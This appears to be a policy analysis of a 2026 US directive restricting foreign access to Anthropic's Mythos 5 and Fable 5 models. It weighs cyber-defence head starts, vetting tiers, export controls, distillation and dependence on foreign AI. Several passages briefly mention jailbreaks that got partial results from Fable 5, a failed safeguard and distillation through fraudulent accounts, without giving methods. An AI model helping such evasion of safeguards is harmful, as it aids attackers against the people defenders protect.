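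Schneier therefore has a reasonable case on finding flaws, but the sceptics' case is weaker on exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Evans's point about the field partly holds, since simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who still needed skilled people to get results.

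Lewis wanted real examples of harm, and by the autumn there was some evidence of strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October", and cites a report that emergency response teams were struggling to keep up. But a disclosure isn't an attack, and defenders using AI to search their own code would also produce a wave of disclosures. The wave does show how much work a strong model creates for the people who have to fix the vulnerabilities.

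### What defenders did with their head start

Giving defenders powerful tools earlier than attackers, or on easier terms, is a strategy called differential access. It requires more than blocking misuse, because the developer must also get the tool to defenders who can use it. How tightly the developer restricts access depends on how dangerous the ability is:

- For low-risk abilities, the developer promotes the tool to everyone.
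- For riskier ones, it vets users and monitors them.
- For the most dangerous, it refuses by default and admits a few defenders.

The developer then chooses defenders by how many people depend on them and whether they can handle the model safely. A company that maintains a web browser does well on both criteria. A rural hospital is important to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model, so a security firm might use the model on the hospital's behalf.

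Project Glasswing put this strategy into practice. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most of the initial partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

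Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of what Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
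| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The count probably misses some repairs, and many of the reports were recent, but a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

The severity ratings should also be discounted. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of the same flaws in September and found that Claude had classed 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the software's maintainers had classed only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.

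Defenders did not always need the restricted model. Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without reporting each flaw to a volunteer and waiting for a fix.

### A test for the head start

Suppose selected defenders get a model today and everyone else waits *T* months. After *g* months, attackers can get a comparable model with no restrictions. Defenders then gain only what they can repair within the shorter of *T* and *g*. If they find *n* flaws a month, and each takes *r* months to go from discovery to an installed patch, the number repaired in time is

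*n* × (min(*T*, *g*) − *r*)

or zero if *r* is longer than the head start.

UK AISI's July estimate of *g* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure with a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares two models directly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the institute's earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

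So take *g* as 5. For *r*, assume one month to check and report a flaw, half a month to write the patch, and a month and a half for users to install it, which makes three months. The half month is Anthropic's reported average for serious flaws, and the other two figures are guesses. If defenders find 1,000 flaws a month, the results are:

| Length of withholding (*T*) | Repaired in time if *r* = 3 months | Repaired in time if *r* = 1.5 months |
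|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1,500 |
| 5 months | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 12 months | 2,000 | 3,500 |

Extending the restriction from five months to twelve doesn't help defenders, because attackers can use the open-weight model by then. Halving the repair time gets another 1,500 flaws fixed in time and doesn't require excluding anyone. A government that wants defenders to benefit from a head start should therefore spend money on reviewers, maintainers and faster updates. Anthropic reached a similar view in June, when it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches.

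The example overstates the benefit of withholding by assuming that reviewers keep pace with the models, when most of the possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard were still waiting for outside review. It also uses a single *g* for all attackers. A criminal gang may have to wait for open weights and then find the hardware to run them, while an intelligence service might steal a model, find a jailbreak or build its own. Lewis writes that China has announced two or three programs that match Mythos at finding flaws. If that is accurate, *g* for the Chinese state could already be close to zero for that skill.

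Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already very useful for attacks. That is a good reason to prepare quickly, but "moot" is too strong. When tested in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at writing exploits, so withholding Mythos gave defenders some months to prepare.

Giving defenders a head start can also backfire. Lohn points out that attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI makes this faster. A developer holding thousands of unrepaired flaws also becomes a target for spies. Lohn still supports early access for defenders, but suggests that whoever finds a flaw should do more of the work of writing and testing the patch, and that the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw should vary with the number of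 flaws reported.

The June directive does badly on this test. It lasted 18 days, barely longer than the average time to write one patch. For the first 14 days, nobody could use Mythos 5, including the defenders who were supposed to benefit. The directive could have made people safer only by preventing attacks during those 18 days or by pushing Anthropic to improve its safeguards. There is no public evidence that it prevented an attack.

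### Is nationality a good guide to danger?

A rule that restricts foreigners' access by nationality treats a nurse in Lyon the same as a military hacker in Beijing, and it does not restrict an American ransomware gang. The hacker is also more likely than the nurse to get past an identity check.

The rule also divides defenders who depend on the same software. Hospitals and banks in France use many of the same browsers, operating systems and encryption libraries as those in the United States. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Fixing such a library protects users in every country, so excluded defenders get part of the benefit. But they can't use the model to examine their own software or network setup. If they are slow to install updates, attackers can also use each new patch to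 work out where their systems are still vulnerable.

Exclusion can also harm Americans. Much American software includes curl, whose lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, is Swedish. Under the June letter, he would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5 on curl's code.

Woodward and Rogoyski liken countries that lack access to frontier models to what researchers call trailing-edge organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and face attackers with better tools than their own. Even a country with competent defenders can end up in this position if its supplier's government restricts exports.

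There is a serious argument for a broad bar on access in an emergency. When a safeguard has just failed, officials don't know how bad the failure is or who has noticed it, and they can't quickly vet millions of users. Most customers lose little by waiting a few weeks for a new model, since older models still work, while a successful attack on a power grid could do great harm. On this view, officials should restrict access broadly at once rather than take a month to write a more precise rule.

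That argument justifies acting quickly and broadly, but it doesn't justify restricting access by nationality, because a jailbreak works just as well from an American account. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, it would have kept serving Fable 5 to Americans before repairing the flaw, including any American criminals and any foreign agents using American identities. Suspending the model for all unvetted users would have closed that gap, and a fixed end date would have forced officials to justify an extension. Anthropic could also have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model until it had a repair, while keeping Fable 5 available for other requests. Approved defenders could have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

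### Vetted users and stronger safeguards

A government could instead support tiers based on a user's work or organisation, or require better safeguards for everyone. The three approaches treat the same people quite differently:

| User | Country or nationality tier | Vetted purpose or organisation | Stronger safeguards for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team at a French hospital | Barred | Full access if it passes | Basic help, but not with attack testing |
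| Criminal in Ohio | Admitted | Barred unless the vetting fails | Must find a jailbreak |
| Foreign spies behind an American front company | Admitted if the front is convincing | Must also show a credible record of security work | Must find a jailbreak |
| Small American clinic with no security staff | Admitted, but can't do much with it | Unlikely to qualify | Basic help |

Vetting by purpose suits the danger best because it checks whether someone has a reason to use the ability and can handle it safely. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more advanced versions of a model, with or without guardrails. It objects mainly that nobody has published common criteria for the current tiers or given rejected applicants a way to appeal. A tier that admits only American organisations, as Mythos 5.1's did at first, has some of the strengths of vetting but also has the defects of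 a country rule.

Nationality can still be useful as one piece of evidence. A government may know from its intelligence services that a particular company is a front, which a developer could not discover from a registration form. The government can warn the developer, or block that company by name, without barring everyone else in the country.

Stronger safeguards have the widest reach, since they also restrict criminals at home. They are less dependable against skilled attackers, who have needed only hours or days to get partial results from Fable 5. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a Mythos-class model. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Its pre-launch tests showed real progress, but officials had some reason to be nervous about such new safeguards.

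Safeguards and vetting work best together, as in Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This arrangement still leaves out the clinic and many hospitals abroad, which could not use Mythos 5 well even if they had it. An approved security firm could test their networks, with permission, and give them a list of repairs.

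## Does withholding models keep a country ahead of its rivals?

A government might want to keep a model from foreigners even if nobody could misuse it, because having sole use of the best model could help its own laboratories, companies and armed forces pull ahead of other countries'. Lutnick gave a different reason for the June directive, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. But many American officials and companies want to stay ahead of China in AI, and they disagree about whether withholding models helps.

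### The case for protecting a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, four weeks before the directive, makes the most detailed case for protecting an American lead. It describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops distillation and has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time at several months or more.

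Anthropic expects a longer lead in AI to spread to other fields. Advanced models can speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and they help build their own successors, so the leading country may extend its lead. Anthropic also expects armies to adopt new capabilities quickly. If a model became much better at coordinating drone swarms, the government that controlled it could deploy that capability within weeks. A close race would also push companies on both sides to skip safety tests.

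The case for withholding models is strongest for military uses. If a Korean company uses an American model to design a better battery, Americans can buy the battery. But if a rival's air force gets the same targeting system as the United States, the American advantage disappears. Exclusive use is therefore worth much more to a military than to an industry that trades with the rest of the world.

Anthropic wants the US government to stop Chinese companies from getting chips and distilling American models, and to promote American AI everywhere else. It has a commercial interest in both, since Chinese laboratories are its competitors and foreign companies are its customers. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the newsletter ChinAI accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring evidence against them.

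Both sides argue mostly from the history of chip controls, because the United States has restricted chips for years and models for only 18 days. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They suspect the controls helped narrow it by forcing China to develop cheaper methods and its own suppliers.

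Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories kept up partly by evading the controls. It cites American prosecutors' charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions.

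Anthropic and Feith have the better evidence on chips. The gap might have closed faster without the controls, and the people who run Chinese laboratories say the shortage hurts. But this doesn't show that withholding models would work. A laboratory can't train a large model without chips, but if it loses access to Claude, it can use other models as coding assistants and sources of training data. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

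### Distillation

In distillation, a lab trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. This saves the lab much of the cost of working out how to teach the same skills, though the copy is usually less capable than the original.

According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned the practice. The White House published a memo about it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign against distillation to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

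The accusers compete with the accused, so evidence from China carries more weight. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. These statements support the claim that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it contributes. Anthropic's paper doesn't estimate how much worse a Chinese model would be without training on American models' answers, and that difference determines how much of a lead the United States could gain by stopping distillation.

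Recent results suggest that withholding a model's strongest version isn't enough to keep a country ahead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, but five months later the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in British hacking tests. Kimi's developer may have trained it without using answers from American models, or may have used answers from those on public sale. One of these was Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.

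A government could prevent distillation completely only by keeping a model off the market, which would also prevent its developer from earning anything from it. A ban on foreign users is a poor substitute, because laboratories that already break the developer's rules by using fraudulent accounts can pose as American customers as easily as foreign ones. Monitoring accounts for bulk collection of outputs addresses the problem more directly and harms honest foreign customers much less.

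### Access as a bargaining tool

Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on trade, AI governance and wider strategic competition. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks will go best if the United States is well ahead.

A government can bargain with access only if the other side wants the model and can't get something similar elsewhere. Washington can't threaten to cut off Chinese companies from Claude or ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve China. It could offer them access, but that offer loses most of its value if a Chinese model will match the American one within months. Access would also make distillation easier. Chatham House doubts that even chip controls are useful for bargaining, though China has found chips much harder to replace than models.

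The US government has more leverage over its allies, because their companies and public services do use American models. But the G7 talks in June ended without an announced agreement, and the allies are the customers American companies most want to keep.

### What withholding costs the supplier

A frontier model costs about the same to train whether its developer sells it in one country or in a hundred, so excluding customers leaves less money for the next model. Anthropic itself lists American companies' revenues and financing among the reasons those companies are ahead. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion, and the companies need customers to pay for it.

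Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call current American export controls "the worst of both worlds" because important technology still reaches China while American companies have less reason to invest.

The directive also worked against the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, warns that the directive came when other countries were already frustrated with American technology companies and wanted more control over their own AI. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that instead of guarding a technological advantage, a country should spread it so widely that everyone else comes to depend on it.

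These critics and Anthropic all want American companies to sell to most of the world, and they differ mainly over how much to deny China. The June directive fitted neither strategy, because it cut off France and India as completely as it did China.

Withholding can also hurt the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that barring foreign nationals from the models locks out most of the engineers who build them.

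That conclusion goes too far. The June letter did not cover American citizens or green card holders, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Someone who trained in Beijing or Toronto may also have since become a citizen. The share of staff who needed a licence must therefore have been lower than 70 percent. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's employees from the Mythos 5 controls after two weeks.

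The risk to recruitment may last longer than the restriction did. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the government settled the matter only for those two models, so it could still restrict any laboratory's next model. A researcher on a work visa who is choosing between San Francisco and London now has to consider that a government letter could take away her main working tool overnight. If she chooses London, the United States loses some of the talent its lead depends on.

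### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists have studied the same problem in banking and telecommunications. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how networks become concentrated as they grow. A new bank joins the messaging service that most other banks already use, which makes that service more attractive to the next bank. Over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and many of them are in the United States.

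A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either power, the government also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States and its allies had both powers over SWIFT, the service banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making its companies cut other countries off.

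Hosted AI models give the United States both powers, at least in practice. Requests from foreign users pass through American companies' servers, and Anthropic has promised to tell the government about patterns of misuse. The June letter worked as a chokepoint within hours, although its legal basis was doubtful.

Farrell and Newman argue that using this power weakens it, because states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use gives others a reason to leave or build a replacement. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman expect a network to erode slowly when adversaries leave, but they think the United States would lose more, and faster, if its allies left, because European countries control some important hubs or could set up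 alternatives.

Some allies began to talk this way in June. Two days after the directive, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed what could happen "with overreliance on certain models" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

The theory fits AI models imperfectly, in a way that weakens the case for withholding them. A bank can't usefully leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too, but a company can replace Claude with another model without its customers or suppliers changing anything. Farrell and Newman noted that the oil market has too many suppliers to provide a single point of control, and the market for ordinary AI tasks is becoming similar. Only the newest models have few substitutes, and that advantage is temporary.

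Other countries also have chokepoints. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If Washington makes a habit of cutting off access to models, Beijing can restrict something harder to replace. Farrell (2026) argues in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* that everyone becomes less secure when every country tries to use its chokepoints.

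### What the market did after June

If withholding drives customers away, the directive should have helped Anthropic's foreign competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser give three examples from the days that followed. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promoted it as one that users anywhere could download and run. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

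Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. The directive may well have influenced the advertising, and perhaps the release dates. But it can't have caused anyone to develop GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes too long. The examples show that competitors expected customers to worry about American export controls, but not that customers switched.

Investors seem to have expected the same. Shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, rose as much as 48 percent after the release, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). But Zhipu had just released its best model, so its shares might have risen anyway.

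OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one API. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The change is large, but it is easy to misread because the second figure covers only the top models.

OpenRouter counts only the tokens that pass through its own service. This leaves out requests that customers send directly to Anthropic or OpenAI or through cloud companies such as AWS, as well as use of ChatGPT's own app and open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. A large bank with a year-long contract, for example, won't appear in the figures. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker than most to move to a cheaper model.

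A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of spending. Suppose that Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens and American ones cost $10. If customers send 61 million tokens to the Chinese models and 39 million to the American ones, they spend $61 on the Chinese models and $390 on the American ones, so the Chinese models have 61 percent of the traffic but less than 14 percent of the revenue. In practice, open-weight models are usually much cheaper, and developers often use them for simple, high-volume jobs.

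The timing also makes it hard to blame the directive. Most of the increase must have come earlier, since it began in late 2024 and Chinese companies already dominated by mid-June. *U.S. Anthropic ban opens door for open-source AI, particularly from China*, an article published in the days after the directive, reports that the four most-used models of the previous week came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. It attributes their popularity, especially in developing countries, to a good balance of price and performance.

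Large companies may behave differently. Anthropic wrote in May that businesses had been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If Anthropic is right, the directive was a bigger threat to American companies than it appears from the OpenRouter figures, because it alarmed customers who had not yet switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world in a post to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

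To isolate the directive's effect, researchers would need to compare foreign and American customers before and after 12 June. Everyone lost Fable 5, but only foreigners learned that they could lose access because of their nationality. If foreign customers moved away faster than American ones using the same products at the same prices, the nationality restriction is the likely cause. Researchers would also have to check where the customers went. A German firm that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI hurt Anthropic but not the United States, while one that moved to Qwen on its own servers may not return to American models.

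The directive probably strengthened a shift to Chinese models that price had already started, but the market figures from June can't show by how much. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This difficulty may have contributed to the reversal, but Lutnick attributed it to a new assessment of the risk and his department's work with Anthropic.

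### When withholding could pay

Suppose a government withholds a model for *T* months, and rivals can get an equally good one elsewhere after *g* months. Let *b* be what it is worth to the country, each month, that its rivals lack the model. Let *c* be the sales its companies lose each month, and *S* the sales they lose later because customers no longer trust them. The country's net gain is

*b* × min(*T*, *g*) − *c* × *T* − *S*

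The benefit stops growing when rivals catch up, but the lost sales continue until the restriction ends. The table compares two 12-month restrictions using invented numbers, with *b* at $1 billion. The broad one bars all foreigners and costs $400 million a month in sales, plus $3 billion later. The narrow one bars only named rivals and costs $50 million a month, plus $300 million later, but half of its benefit is lost because some rivals get access through intermediaries.

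| Lead over rivals (*g*) | Broad restriction | Narrow restriction that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Loses $2.8 billion | Gains $1.6 billion |
| 18 months | Gains $4.2 billion | Gains $5.1 billion |

With these numbers, the broad restriction is worthwhile only if the lead is long. The narrow one is worthwhile in both cases, although it works half as well, because it doesn't affect most paying customers. The result would change if *b* were much larger, as it might be for a model that gave an army a decisive advantage. A government might then accept almost any loss of sales. But a simpler option would be to have the developer build that capability only for the armed forces.

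Foreign customers can also find substitutes within the supplier country. The June letter covered two models from one company, so they could still use OpenAI's. To protect a national lead, the government would have to restrict every American model of similar strength, which would multiply the lost sales.

Short, sudden restrictions do worst under this formula. With the same invented numbers, eighteen days of the broad restriction, or about 0.6 of a month, would bring $600 million in benefits and cost $240 million in immediate sales. Customers' distrust might still cost billions later, because it depends less on how long they lost access than on whether they expect to lose it again.

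Several analysts focus on that expectation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers are justified. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for the government to have an option between inaction and a complete shutdown.

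A government can reduce *S* while keeping the restriction by publishing the list of barred companies, promising existing customers several months' notice and stating what would end the restriction. A hospital in Lyon could then sign a contract for an American model knowing that a dispute over a Chinese laboratory would not affect it. But a government that wants leverage in bargaining with its allies has to keep the threat of cutting them off believable, and a more believable threat gives the hospital more reason to buy from someone else.

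## What can countries without a frontier developer do?

In early June 2026, the Japanese government and some of Japan's financial institutions got access to Claude Mythos to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). About a week later, the June directive barred them from using the newer Mythos 5. Japan is a close American ally, but the directive made no exceptions for allies. The restrictions also applied to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*.

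Nearly every country relies on another country's frontier models. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. If the US government orders a developer to stop serving Japan, a bank in Osaka can lose access to its model the same day, and the Japanese government can only ask the US to restore it.

Foreign users had lost access to American software by government order before the June directive. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) reports that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has been unable to use American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The June directive was broader than these measures against one country and one person, since it restricted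 friends and adversaries alike.

### What governments did after the directive

The **European Union** first asked for better treatment. On 14 June the European Commission, its executive, cautioned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, according to China Daily (2026), a Chinese state-owned newspaper. The next day the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation on frontier AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that on 1 July a spokesman said the Commission still hoped to get Mythos and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The two models come from different suppliers under the same government.

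Much of the EU's spending plan predates the directive. On 3 June, the Commission published a package on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, with a target of €422 billion in total investment over a decade. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had not decided how to finance the package, and that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

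The Commission then presented an AI cybersecurity plan on 7 July (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). On 30 July it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026). In November it was considering a €50 billion fund to reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology (Stanciuc, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, 2026). European countries have also agreed to set up a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, with initial funding of over €1 billion (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

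**France** sought both alternatives to American models and renewed access to them. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that President Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint French and Indian AI effort on 14 June. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, according to Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026). On 17 June, Macron met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit and planned to push for European access to their best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

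In **Britain**, the Labour MP Al Carns wrote on 13 June that British hospitals had been piloting the model when it became unavailable. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. But the government had already committed most of the money that Woodward and Rogoyski list, including £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and a £500 million programme, begun in April, to invest in domestic AI firms. A hardware plan published in June added £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030.

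**Japan** published a draft revision of its national AI plan on 19 June. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) says the country must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". The plan would make computing for government, defence and critical infrastructure more independent, and make Japanese chips, equipment and materials harder for other countries to do without. Its opening chapters don't mention the directive, and officials had probably written most of it before 12 June.

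Press coverage of the reactions focused mostly on rich countries, and no official response from a lower-income government seems to have attracted much attention. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, a commentary in the Nigerian outlet News Times, argues that states claiming strategic autonomy can no longer treat AI as a service to buy abroad when they need it. **India** and **Kenya** already had programmes that partly fit this advice. India supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and has a new supercomputer with American chips and Emirati funding. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract data centres, with foreign partners supplying the hardware and platforms.

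### Why most countries cannot match the leaders

Estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a training programme for a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a country that spends $300 million to match the best model this year would have to spend about $4.1 billion to match the best model three years later.

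The country also needs a data center where it can train a model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the leading laboratories have know-how that a newcomer can't simply buy.

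The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has its own family of open-weight models, but it still depends on American chips and accepts American export conditions.

The cost of matching an existing model also falls over time, which helps countries that are content to stay behind the leaders. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country could match the $300 million model two years later for less than $40 million, although the leaders would have better models by then.

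The European Union has the strongest case for trying to develop frontier models anyway. The French AI and Digital Council thinks it would be risky for Europe to give up developing them and concentrate on applications. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether an all-out race is worthwhile if the gap is only a few percentage points.

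Wachter's advice fits the budgets better. The EU's €422 billion target, if met, would provide about $49 billion a year for chips, cloud computing and everything else, roughly a fifteenth of what the largest cloud companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The joint laboratory's first €1 billion would buy less than half of one 100,000-chip cluster. An EU envoy said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, when four to seven of those months will have passed.

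### Six partial remedies

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries combine several cheaper measures. The dollar ranges in the table are their rough estimates, except the range for the open-weight reserve, which is calculated below.

| Option | What it protects against | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Sudden loss of the newest models | Concessions on trade or security | The supplier country can break its promise |
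| Models on domestic servers | Loss of a foreign service; foreign access to sensitive data | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs imported chips and a model the country may run itself |
| Open-weight reserve | Loss of every closed model | $2 million to $3 million in hardware for one very large model | Behind the frontier; later versions may stay closed |
| Regional pooling | Costs too high for one country | Over €1 billion for Europe's joint laboratory | Slow; members must agree on who uses it |
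| Talent | Inability to judge, adapt or run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year, including testing | Trained people emigrate |
| Basic cyber security | Most attacks seen so far | Usually far less than training a model | Doesn't replace a lost model |

Only a guarantee of access can keep the newest closed models available to countries without a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski want it to resemble agreements on energy supply, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks the terms. Countries may have to make political concessions to secure one. The UAE, for example, accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for its partnership with the United States.

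Allies can also make concessions without getting guaranteed access in return. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, while the United States was still restricting their access to frontier models, as Axios notes. The Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again. A supplier's promise of access is more believable if breaking it would hurt the supplier. The Netherlands, home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Japan can bargain on that basis, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

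Domestic servers secure access only if the country also controls the model that runs on them. If a hospital in Lyon uses Claude from a data centre outside Paris, Anthropic can still cut it off. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting data and computing in France would not prevent this, though it might give France some leverage in negotiations. Many national projects have the same weakness. About 70 percent of the projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of the partners are American. A chip embargo would have a less immediate effect, because the country could keep using the chips it already has, though it could not expand its data centres.

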